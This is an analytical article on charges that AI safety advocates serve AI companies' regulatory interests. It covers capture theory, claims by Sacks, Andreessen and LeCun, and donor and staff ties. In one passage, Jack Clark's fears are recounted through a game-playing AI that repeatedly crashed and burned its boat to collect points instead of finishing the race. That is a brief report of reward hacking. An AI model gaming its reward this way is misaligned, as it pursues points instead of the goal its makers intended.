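# Accusations that AI safety advocates serve AI developers, and their effect on policy alliances

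## What does it mean to call a safety advocate captured?

Critics often accuse people who campaign for laws on advanced artificial intelligence of serving, knowingly or not, the companies that build it. They borrow a term from economics, regulatory capture, which means regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The campaigners could lose allies who believe the accusation, and few AI bills have much chance of passing without an alliance.

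The dispute centres on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic receives most of the criticism. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021, and it publicly identifies itself with safety and calls for regulation. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for rules and independent testing, at a time when their companies were expected to list on the stock market. The Los Angeles Times asked what they had to gain in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

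Safety advocates work outside AI companies and campaign for rules against severe harm from advanced AI. Better-known groups include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI. AI ethics and digital rights groups care mainly about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power, and some of them regard talk of human extinction as a diversion. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint, telling the Los Angeles Times that existential risk was again crowding out existing dangers, including military AI that kills people.

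Investors are on both sides. Some back start-ups that would have to comply with new rules, while others hold shares in Anthropic and also fund safety groups. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models. They cannot recall a released model, so rules that require control over its use burden them heavily. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of stoking fear with questionable studies to shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

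### What Stigler claimed

Most people think of capture as the corruption of a government agency. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a post on the blog The Third Bit, uses the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, investigators found that the agency had taken meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. The post presents this as a textbook case of what the economist George Stigler described in 1971.

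Calling a safety advocate captured doesn't quite match what Stigler described in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no private party has, and an industry that wants to use it offers a political party the two things a party needs, votes and resources, in exchange. Resources include campaign contributions and the services of a businessman who chairs a fund-raising committee. All of this can be legal, and Stigler was not writing about bribes. He did not even use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

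Stigler listed four things an industry seeks from government: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. Subsidies are often less attractive than barriers to entry, because they draw in new firms that take a share, while barriers keep the gain among existing firms. His main example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since Congress created it in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses little and would have to spend time learning about them, whereas the industry has a lot at stake.

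The two accounts of capture call for different remedies. If gifts corrupted a sound agency, honest officials can repair it. Stigler thought an agency would change only if its political support changed. He wrote that economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads were like people who criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries, because the commission was responding to its political support. Someone who makes Stigler's charge against an AI law therefore doesn't have to show that anyone was corrupt, but does have to identify who obtained the law, who supplied it and what the supplier got in return.

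Stigler's own evidence was thin. In one test, he found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railroad hauls were long, which meant that trucks competed less with trains. This is consistent with farmers and railroads getting the rules they wanted. But Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that long hauls may just be typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. They add that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both.

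Later scholars have treated capture as a matter of degree. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less good than it could be but still worth having, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule. They suspect that strong capture is quite rare. So even if a company did influence an AI bill, the bill may still be better than no bill.

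They also think the more common form today is "corrosive" capture, in which firms push for less regulation. Accusers on different sides of the AI debate can therefore all speak of capture while wanting opposite things. Sacks and LeCun object to rules that would burden start-ups or open models. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* applies "corporate capture" to any process by which regulation and public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. That definition covers weakened laws as well as burdensome ones.

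Nobody in this literature defines the capture of an *advocate*. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the term from agencies to legislatures, but both hold public power, which a campaign group lacks. Stigler's theory is not much help either. ProMarket reports that Sam Peltzman, the economist who formalized it, concedes that it has no role for public-interest groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club.

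### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle described the missing role in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Some years earlier, he had taken a government job reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them.

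In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle explained this with the example of Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because customers can't buy it anywhere else that day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought this kind of regulation does best when there is a real public concern and the "solution" happens to move money from one group to another, in this case from bartenders to bootleggers.

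The bootlegger doesn't have to pay the Baptist, deceive him or ever meet him. The Baptist is valuable to him because he is sincere. The bootlegger's profit is no evidence either way about whether the town is better off with its bars shut on Sundays.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, has applied the model directly, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and the large AI companies as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of directly seeking to capture regulators. It objects that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and new entrants, so the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law itself.

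The model doesn't support that last step. The result is the same only if the advocates want the law that the companies would have written, and one has to check this provision by provision. An advantage for big firms also doesn't necessarily make a rule bad. Peltzman's own example, in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is drug approval. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can afford it far better than small innovators can, yet the requirement may still do more good than harm.

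### Four different charges

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column published in September, combines several different charges. The columnist notes that several safety groups get money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, and that Anthropic wants outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to have desks and badges in its offices. He predicts that a federal approval process would suit Anthropic and hurt start-ups. He concludes that "The people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated." A reader could take that sentence to mean at least four things.

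Calling a safety advocate captured could mean that they take their position because someone pays them to. To show this, an accuser needs evidence of a payment from a company, or from someone acting for it, and of a link between the money and the position. That link could be a contract, an instruction, a condition on a grant, or a change of view that followed the payment and has no better explanation. Funders look for people who already agree with them, so a grant alone doesn't show that the money bought the position. In the related case of American regulators, Moss and Carpenter think that unspoken exchange is much more typical than explicit purchase.

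A milder charge is that advocates depend on something the industry or its investors can withhold, such as grants, access to unreleased models or the next job, and soften their positions without being told to. Budgets and career histories can establish the dependence, but the softening is harder to prove because it consists largely of things not said. Evidence for it would be that groups with more to lose take systematically softer positions than similar groups with less to lose. Another form of dependence involves no fear of loss. James Kwak, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, calls it cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's view of the world so completely that they believe they serve the public by advancing its agenda. Advocates who share social and professional circles with AI company staff could plausibly do the same. But shared beliefs don't show who persuaded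 whom, and where a company's founders themselves worried about AI risk, the advocates may have influenced the company instead.

An advocate may also be in the Baptist's position, sincere but useful to industry. The advocate's finances are then irrelevant, and the evidence has to come from who would bear the rule's costs, which firms would gain on their rivals, and what the companies said about the rule in private as well as in public. Even a clear gain is limited evidence of capture, since every regulatory decision favours somebody. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and the decision later became a classic example of capture because it protected existing stations from competition. But when David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record, they found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group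 had supported the decision, including listeners and manufacturers. An accusation based on usefulness alone is also nearly impossible to rebut, because large companies can afford almost any rule more easily than small ones can.

The most serious version of the accusation is that the advocate's organisation is a front group, one that presents itself as independent while a company funds or directs it. An accuser has to prove both the pretence of independence and the company's role. A group that discloses and explains its corporate funding may still become dependent on it, but it is not misrepresenting itself. If the money comes from a foundation whose founder owns shares in Anthropic, rather than from Anthropic itself, the accuser would have to show that the donor was acting for the company or that the company helped direct the group's work.

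Each of these charges can be true without the others. Yandle's Baptists were useful but took no money. A donor with Anthropic shares could fund a campaign to halt all frontier development, which would be very bad for Anthropic. An evaluator that depends on access to models might keep quiet about a weak bill, which would make it dependent and useful even if it had never taken a position for pay. A front group can employ people who believe what they write. If the assertions in the Townhall columnist's opinion piece are true, the grants are relevant to dependence and the forecast about start-ups is relevant to usefulness, but nothing he reports shows that Anthropic directs a safety group. He says the strongest evidence is an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asks Congress to require transparency and audits and doesn't mention product liability. The essay is evidence of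 what a company wants, but not of why anyone else wants something similar.

### What the label could do to an alliance

An accusation of capture may change how people work together, whether or not it is true. Some alliances are lobbying coalitions, in which organisations openly act together on a particular bill. Others are advocacy coalitions, whose members share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years, even if they never sign anything together. No published study appears to measure how accusations of capture affect either kind in AI policy, so most evidence has to come from individual cases.

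The clearest effect would be a group withdrawing from a joint campaign and citing the association with industry. Perhaps more often, groups would refuse to sign jointly in the first place. Two groups can support the same bill in separate letters, and an outsider reading only the letters can't easily tell whether the second group feared being called captured, disliked a clause or never received the draft.

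Advocates may also distance themselves from a company. In October 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* rejected a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to congressional offices. In November the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", Mint reported in *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Leading figures from the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and ControlAI signed it, according to The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to all of them.

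These may be partly effects of the accusation, but the critics gave other grounds. The November statement pointed out that in February of that year Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short, and it alleged that the company had tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Advocates who believed this would have had reason to break with the company even if nobody had accused them of serving it. Distance from the company can also attract new partners. Mint notes that supporters of faster AI development backed the campaign alongside people who want to slow it down.

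Finally, advocates may change their demands. They might exempt small developers from a bill, drop a licensing scheme that seems to shield large companies from competition, or ask for liability rules that those companies would strongly oppose. This could affect the eventual law more than any walkout, but it would be the hardest effect to detect, because the coalition stays whole and only the drafts differ. Dated drafts would show that a demand changed after the accusation, but not that embarrassment was the reason. Some advocates may have been persuaded that a rule would crush start-ups, which is also an ordinary policy argument.

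## What do investors, officials and rival developers allege?

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely expect AI to cause a disaster, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail" but, by his account, those banks grew much larger after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act.

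A month later he explained on a podcast how the cartel would work, as Confino reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (2023). An AI company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to get through the compliance checklists. He thought AI was worse than usual because the big companies also wanted protection from open source, and he said policymakers in Washington were trying to work out how to ban open source. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before Congress that May, and many executives had since called for regulation. But Andreessen didn't say which companies he meant, and his firm declined to give examples, so nobody could check the charge against any company's lobbying.

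Open-weight developers had the most to lose from a ban, and Andreessen sat on the board of one of them, Meta. In the essay he called for no regulatory barriers to open source. He proposed dealing with criminals who misuse AI by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He also conceded that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and that one has to consider their arguments too.

### Sacks against Anthropic

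Sacks made his October 2025 accusation in reply to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". One reason was that AI systems can pursue a badly chosen goal in ways their makers never wanted. He and Amodei had once watched a program in a boat-racing game repeatedly crash its boat and set it on fire to collect points, without ever finishing the race. Another reason was that he saw AI systems beginning to help design their successors.

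Clark's proposals were much milder than his fears. He wanted companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies like his own to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He didn't call for licences or for limits on open models. His remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" best fits Sacks's reading. Clark expected such a crisis and wanted transparency rules in place before it came.

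On 14 October Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The Decoder reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

Amodei replied a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but didn't think the states should wait for Congress. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's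 customers, so harming them would make no sense. This argument is weaker than the one about the exemption, because a company can want start-ups to build products on its models and still prefer that none of them build a rival model.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks responded by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was not on Hoffman's list of responsible developers, endorsed Sacks. These remarks do not show whether Anthropic's proposals would hurt start-ups.

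Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on his years of reporting on corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" when they express fear about AI. Even if he is right, Sacks's charge could still be partly true, because a company can believe in a danger and also profit from the rules against it.

### LeCun and the cyberattack report

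In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models in a large espionage campaign, and said it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation in response, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said those people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

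Another critic, in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, complained that Anthropic had spent the whole report highlighting how its AI could help intruders. But a weak report doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to ban open models, and this one was an odd way to argue for a ban, because the attackers had used Anthropic's own closed model. The incident supports a case against open weights only with the further argument that Anthropic could intervene because it controlled access to the model, whereas nobody could have cut off attackers who had downloaded one. That argument is reasonable, and LeCun could have disputed it without guessing at anyone's motives.

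### A "DMV for AI"

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking the idea of a "FINRA for AI", named after the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. He called the self-regulation a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He described this as a "DMV for AI", after the motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for their licences, and predicted that the wait would let China win and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture". The quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks. In May 2025 he had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but thought Anthropic was exaggerating them.

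The argument grew heated after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim. Baker's claim is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, so it is weak evidence. Amodei did reply on policy, saying Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

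Sacks's complaints about the approval queue and about regulatory capture partly conflict. If only the most capable models have to wait for approval, the queue delays Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while the companies behind them catch up. It protects the leaders only if their challengers also have to wait.

### How a safety rule could keep out rivals

The economic argument is that some legal duties create the barrier to entry Stigler described, whatever anyone's motives. Duties such as audits cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose one costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn relays, so Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on the duty. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Investors who foresee this will fund fewer challengers, so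 the existing companies will face less competition.

Product liability, by contrast, grows with the harm that a company's products do, so the Townhall columnist finds it suspicious that Anthropic asks for audits. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Sacks went further and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". A government certificate that shielded a company from lawsuits would be a large benefit, and anyone could check the bill for such a provision.

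Under a law like SB 53, the duties begin only above a size threshold, so the start-up with $20 million in revenue pays nothing. The Townhall columnist seems to have this backwards when he warns that, under an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." A start-up whose models fell below the threshold wouldn't need approval. A company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on the $10 million duty, which is a burden, but a small one compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. Clark wrote in 2025 that frontier developers had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on training infrastructure, and he expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next. Amodei likewise thinks the need for computing power concentrates the industry whatever the rules are.

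Unlike a revenue threshold, though, a capability threshold doesn't exempt a small company with a very capable model. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Under this proposal, a small team with a very capable open model would face the same test as Anthropic.

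The price of the test might not be the main problem for an open-weight developer. If passing required it to monitor users or withdraw a model later, it couldn't comply however much it spent. Townhall's columnist names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, and also says Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year. Meta can afford audits, but a duty incompatible with publishing a model's parameters could hurt it. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but whether they would depends on what a developer has to do to pass.

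Amodei also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. He argued that distillation lets China extract the capabilities of American models. A crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitators, much like the measures against substitutes on Stigler's list. Anthropic had already tried to limit distillation without a law. When it released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it switched users to an older model without telling them if their requests looked like distillation. It apologised after researchers accused it of trying to hinder open-source research, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The commercial motive is easier to see here than in SB 53, although the security argument may also be sound.

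Kahn accepts that large companies can comply with safety rules more easily, but he thinks the rules still leave the public better off. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws. A kitchen costs much less than a data centre, though, so his other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. The car industry is somewhat concentrated, but he doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

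In early August 2026, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Some smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). A company can't prepare for rules it can't read, and the major developers were meeting officials that same week. So a barrier to entry can arise even under an administration that rejects most AI regulation.

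### Do the companies behave as the charge predicts?

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, according to Nolan's 2025 article. If the law had helped large developers at the expense of start-ups, the others would have had reason to support it too. Anthropic doesn't welcome every rule either, if its critics are right that it tried to weaken bills in California and New York. This evidence refutes only the crudest version of the charge, that big companies gain from any regulation. A company that wanted to capture regulation would still support the bills that suited it and try to rewrite the rest.

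Who chooses the evaluators may be a better test. Conrad Stosz used to lead CAISI, the federal agency that evaluates AI models. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the agency and were instead promising to set their own audit terms and pick their own evaluators. Stosz now works for an evaluation organisation, so he has an interest in the outcome. The report also quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, who thinks the largest companies are using safety to build a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, which doesn't require a law.

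Sacks proposed a test in September 2026, writing that if Anthropic and OpenAI really thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they could slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, so it can claim to have done some of this. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground to others, so one that refuses could still be sincere in asking for a rule that binds everyone.

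Anthropic may also have suffered politically. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Sacks's criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of the company. Sacks denied this and noted that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. In June 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5, and the model was available again by early July, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026). It is unclear how much Anthropic's lobbying contributed to the restriction. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) mentions an ongoing feud, but describes the restriction as an attempt to prevent an AI hacking crisis.

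A company that only wanted favours from the government would probably have avoided such a feud, though it might have accepted the damage if it expected a larger gain later. Anthropic could withstand the damage, since its annualised revenue in August 2026 was more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025.

### The accusers' own interests

Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". His own firm invests in AI companies that new rules might burden. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, remarked that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen gets paid. By Andreessen's test, an investor who profits when AI grows quickly is probably a bootlegger for deregulation. The test is a poor one for either side, because it would apply to nearly everyone who works on the subject.

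Sacks, a venture capitalist, was also a White House adviser when he accused Anthropic in 2025, so he could influence the rules he complained about, unlike Anthropic's critics outside government. Musk owned a competitor, and LeCun still worked for Meta. All three stood to gain from lighter rules or worked for companies that did. The corresponding charge against them would be what Moss and Carpenter call "corrosive" capture. Proving it would likewise require showing that the money or the job shaped the position, or that the lighter rules served the industry at the public's expense.

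There is a little evidence that LeCun's job at Meta doesn't fully explain his views. He left the company at the end of 2025, but in a 2026 speech at a United Nations event, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he still argued that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI and that the resulting rules could destroy open-source alternatives.

### From companies to independent advocates

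Andreessen had already included advocates in the charge in 2023, when he wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". But he was describing whole professions, and his evidence was poor. One of his links went to a Stanford report that, as Jacobs pointed out, found many benefits in AI as well as dangers.

Officials took up this wider accusation in October 2025. Days after Sacks attacked Anthropic, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex". According to Nolan, he accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. These claims about the groups' aims and lobbying don't show that they served Anthropic.

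In September 2026, the accusers began to name organisations and grants after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). Sacks also said that month that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In *Follow the Power*, the commentator amuse listed grants from Jaan Tallinn's fund to several groups, including Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, whose leaders had quickly shared Coxon's announcement, but conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. By late November, Wilcox (2026) had argued in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* that the links between Anthropic's backers and think tanks and media projects also deserve scrutiny.

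Sacks and the defence official Emil Michael have also used the phrase "regulatory capture" against people outside the safety movement. The policy commentator Dean Ball wrote that the administration would eventually see an advantage in creating "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Sacks wondered whether Ball was "confessing to a regulatory capture strategy", although Ball said he was only making a prediction, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

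Some of the accused make a similar charge against the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now leads the AI Futures Project, called the companies' talk of caution "a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will" in the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. He fears that the companies will use public alarm to avoid strict rules rather than to obtain them, as Sacks fears.

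## What do the ties of money and staff show?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is an Anthropic investor whose fund supports several safety groups. According to Amuse on X, he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Wilcox also says Tallinn led the round, and adds that Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, led a much larger one in 2022. Townhall columnist Erick Erickson says, probably mistakenly, that Moskovitz led the 2021 round. Erickson disclosed at the end of his column that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of it.

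Moskovitz's stake is harder to trace. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic holding into an unnamed non-profit vehicle. Forbes valued it at $500 million that November and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Wilcox puts Anthropic's value at roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in late 2026. If the holding was still 0.8%, it was then worth about $12 billion.

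Moskovitz said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." That is a fair answer to the charge that he funds safety groups to enrich himself. But a foundation can give away more when its shares rise, so the groups it supports could gain from Anthropic's success even though nobody at the company pays them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grant-maker that advises Moskovitz and his wife, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. The latest tax filing of the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't mention Anthropic, but it lumps private investments together, so it doesn't reveal where the shares are held.

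### Where the donors' money went

Tallinn's grants are easier to check because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of the grants the fund recommended that he make in 2025. The total was $34.33 million, of which about 86% went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some of the money was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

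| Group | Recommended in 2025 | Part that required matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | none |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | none |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | none |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Encode AI | $516,000 | none |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | none |

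Most of the critics' figures match this list. But Erickson wrote that the first three people to amplify Coxon's resignation all "run groups" that get money through the fund. One was Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which is not on the list. Amuse on X instead cites the grant to the AI Policy Institute. The two organisations may be related, but neither critic shows how. Another of the three, Nathan Calvin, is Encode's general counsel and doesn't run it.

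Tallinn also gives outsiders real influence over where his money goes, though they come from a small circle. Twelve recommenders scored the applications in 2025, and he decided how far to defer to each of them and could adjust the final amounts. Nearly all of Encode's money came from a panel that included Zvi Mowshowitz, who later rejected Anthropic's draft bill. The recommenders also included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, although their panel accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's total.

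Coefficient Giving is a much larger donor. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses grants from it of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI measures progress in AI and doesn't campaign for laws. Erickson claims, without giving a source, that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". If that total includes grants like these, it overstates the spending on advocacy.

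### Fellows in Congress and staff who move

The argument about donors reached Washington well before Sacks took it up. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would focus lawmakers on the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than on present harms, which would benefit leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had links to those companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit.

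That December, Politico described a second programme, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science ran with support from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. It is closer to what people usually mean by industry influence, because the companies themselves helped fund people who would advise the Senate. In both cases a donor gained access to the places where bills are written. Showing capture would require finding a bill or memo that a fellow changed and showing that the change suited the donor.

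People also move between the companies, their funders and the groups that watch them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Wilcox notes that Anthropic has hired former Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to the AI Futures Project.

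The effect of a staff tie depends on whether the person is moving to a company or has left it. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to be polite about it now, while someone who has left may have a grudge or still own shares. Karnofsky's marriage is the most serious of these ties, because his spouse's fortune depended on one of the companies that his organisation's grantees wanted to regulate. He disclosed the marriage publicly, so others can take it into account, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

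### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof for claims of capture. An accuser should first say what the public interest required, in a form that others could refute. The accuser then has to show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, the accuser needs evidence that the industry deliberately sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

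A natural way to start judging a tie's effect on an advocacy group is to ask what the group would have sought without it, and some groups have a record that helps answer this. MIRI had been warning about advanced AI for well over a decade before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's investors can't have bought that opinion. They could still have influenced which laws MIRI asks for, and an accuser could look for a change in its proposals after the money arrived.

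A grant, a shared office or a former job shows that somebody had an opportunity to influence a group. The group's agreement with Anthropic adds little evidence of actual influence, because the agreement may have a common cause. Suppose a donor who fears an AI disaster invests in the company he considers most careful and also gives to groups that campaign for safety laws. The company and the groups will agree about a lot, but they would have agreed even if the donor had never met either. Anthropic's founders, its early investors and many safety advocates came from the same circles, particularly effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

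When Anthropic's commercial interest conflicts with what the group has always said it wants, a captured group is likely to soften its position or go quiet, while one that merely shares the company's fears is likely to oppose the company.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", the Associated Press (2026) reported. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

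Critics looked closely at the first half-hour after Coxon posted his thread. The Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before he posted. Amuse on X cites an investigator, Parker Thayer, as saying that Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo all shared the thread with comments within 15 minutes. Someone who worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving did the same after about 27 minutes. Wilcox adds that a communications firm, DEY, was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day and has also worked with people linked to groups such as MIRI.

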